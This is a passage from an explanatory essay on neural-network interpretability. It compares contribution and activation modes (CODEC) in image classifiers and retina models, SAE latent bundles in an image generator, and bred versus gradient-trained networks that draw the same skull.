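A better test is to change the network. For each category, Melander and colleagues took the most closely related mode and either removed its most important channels or kept only those. In the example they describe in detail, the black widow spider, they removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most relevant modes. This greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows but barely affected other categories. When they kept only the relevant channels, the network could still recognize black widows but almost nothing else.

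Over the 1,000 categories, contribution modes identified such channels more reliably than activation modes did, and eliminating a category took fewer removals. The tests became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of layers, and they also worked for broader groups of categories. So the network uses these channels to recognize the category. But the tests concern whole categories, so they don't show what each channel detects or whether the network has a separate signal for the spider's legs.

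Melander and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the output through each mode. Two modes related to violins picked out different things, including shiny wood and hands, and did so in pictures of other categories too. Finer signals like these would help with "dog nose" because they are both recognizable and linked to an effect on the output. However, the evidence is only a few example pictures, and the researchers did not remove the wood or hand signal separately.

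In the vision transformer ViT-B, removing the channels of a contribution mode still harmed the intended category more than others, but less selectively than in ResNet-50. One reason is that each transformer layer adds its output to a vector that already carries the results of earlier layers, so removing an entire attention or feedforward layer lowers accuracy by only about 10%. Melander and colleagues also summed contributions over all image patches, as they had over positions in ResNet-50, and suspect that this doesn't suit transformers.

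The clearest sign that representing something differs from using it comes from a transformer. In the vectors passed between layers, activation modes matched the categories better than contribution modes did. Yet in the second half of the network, removing the activation modes for a category harmed performance on other categories more than on the intended one. A researcher who chose a signal for "dog" only because it correlated with dogs could therefore pick one that works against the answer "dog".

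### Combined modes in the retina

The same method, CODEC, can show how a single nerve cell comes to signal different things at different times. Melander and colleagues applied it to three-layer networks trained to predict the responses of 4 to 17 retinal ganglion cells to natural scenes. Earlier studies had used contributions to find the filters behind the burst after a missing flash one at a time, whereas CODEC looks for groups of filters. Melander and colleagues measured contributions to how unexpected the cells' joint response was, so a positive contribution made the response more unusual.

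They also calculated a cell's instantaneous receptive field, which is the pattern of brightness changes that would most increase its response at a given moment. A mode that was active alone produced similar receptive fields in different cells. When several modes were active together, the receptive field depended on the combination. It was sometimes the familiar centre with an opposing surround and sometimes a slanted or textured pattern.

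A burst from such a cell is a coarse signal for several visual patterns. The cell's firing rate alone may not distinguish them, but the brain also receives the responses of neighbouring cells, which the same modes drive in different proportions. This result comes from a model. The responses of the model's units resemble recordings from real interneurons (the cells between the receptors and the ganglion cells), so experimenters could test the prediction by stimulating or silencing particular interneurons.

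### Dozens of latents for one dog

Image editing tests a signal in the opposite direction, by adding it and checking what the network generates. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes an editor for the image generator SDXL-Turbo. The editor works on an early layer that determines the picture's overall composition and divides it into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. About 10 of the SAE's 10,240 latents are active in each patch, so a whole picture can have hundreds of active latents.

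Individual latents were too specific for most edits. To move a dog or add one to a new picture, the editor had to combine dozens of latents into a single "dog" unit. It found these units by applying non-negative matrix factorisation, which Lee and Seung had used on faces, to a table of how active each latent was at each patch. Three to eight units per picture usually gave the parts that a person might want to edit, such as a galloping horse, a grassy field and the trees behind it.

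No single latent represented a complete cat's head, but there were latents for cats' eyes, for the fur around the face and for close-ups. Adding the whole bundle of latents to the picture produced a cat's head, while adding only the strongest one produced an odd creature. In this layer, the coarse signal "cat's head" therefore affected the picture through a combination of finer signals. The network may still have a general direction for cats, which the SAE could have missed through feature splitting. The bundles are also specific to each picture, so "dog" in one picture may be a different set of latents from "dog" in another.

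Some of the latents worked with many different subjects. One for hands on a distressed face made monkeys raise their paws and Minecraft figures raise their block-shaped arms. Because the latent doesn't specify what kind of hand to draw, later layers must combine it with information about the subject, as they would have to combine "nose" with "dog" to draw a dog's nose.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

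Knowing everything a network does may not be enough to determine which signals it uses. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The second had the same layers and learned to copy the first network's picture almost perfectly through gradient descent, the usual training method.

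Because the input is only a position, the researchers could display every neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right sides matched from an early layer on, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the last layer, the neurons showed irregular patches, and changing one weight distorted the whole picture.

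The trained network might have the same tidy features in directions that combine several neurons, since a rotation can hide features, as in the example with two features turned by 45 degrees. To check, Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still produced recognizable variations. These results make a simple rotation unlikely, though they don't rule out every other way of separating the features.

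The trained network in this comparison also had little need for separate signals, because it only had to reproduce one fixed picture and never had to draw a skull with a different nose. A reusable nose signal would be more useful in a network that processes thousands of dogs from different angles. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and don't claim that gradient descent always leads to such disorder. They give a possible example from a larger network, the 2020 language model GPT-3. It added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but gave the wrong total each time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese.

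Larger models can stop making such addition errors without learning one general method of adding. Similarly, no test of the pixels in the two skull images could distinguish the networks that produced them. A classifier could also recognize every dog in a test set using a single nose signal, a different nose signal for each breed, or no nose signal at all.
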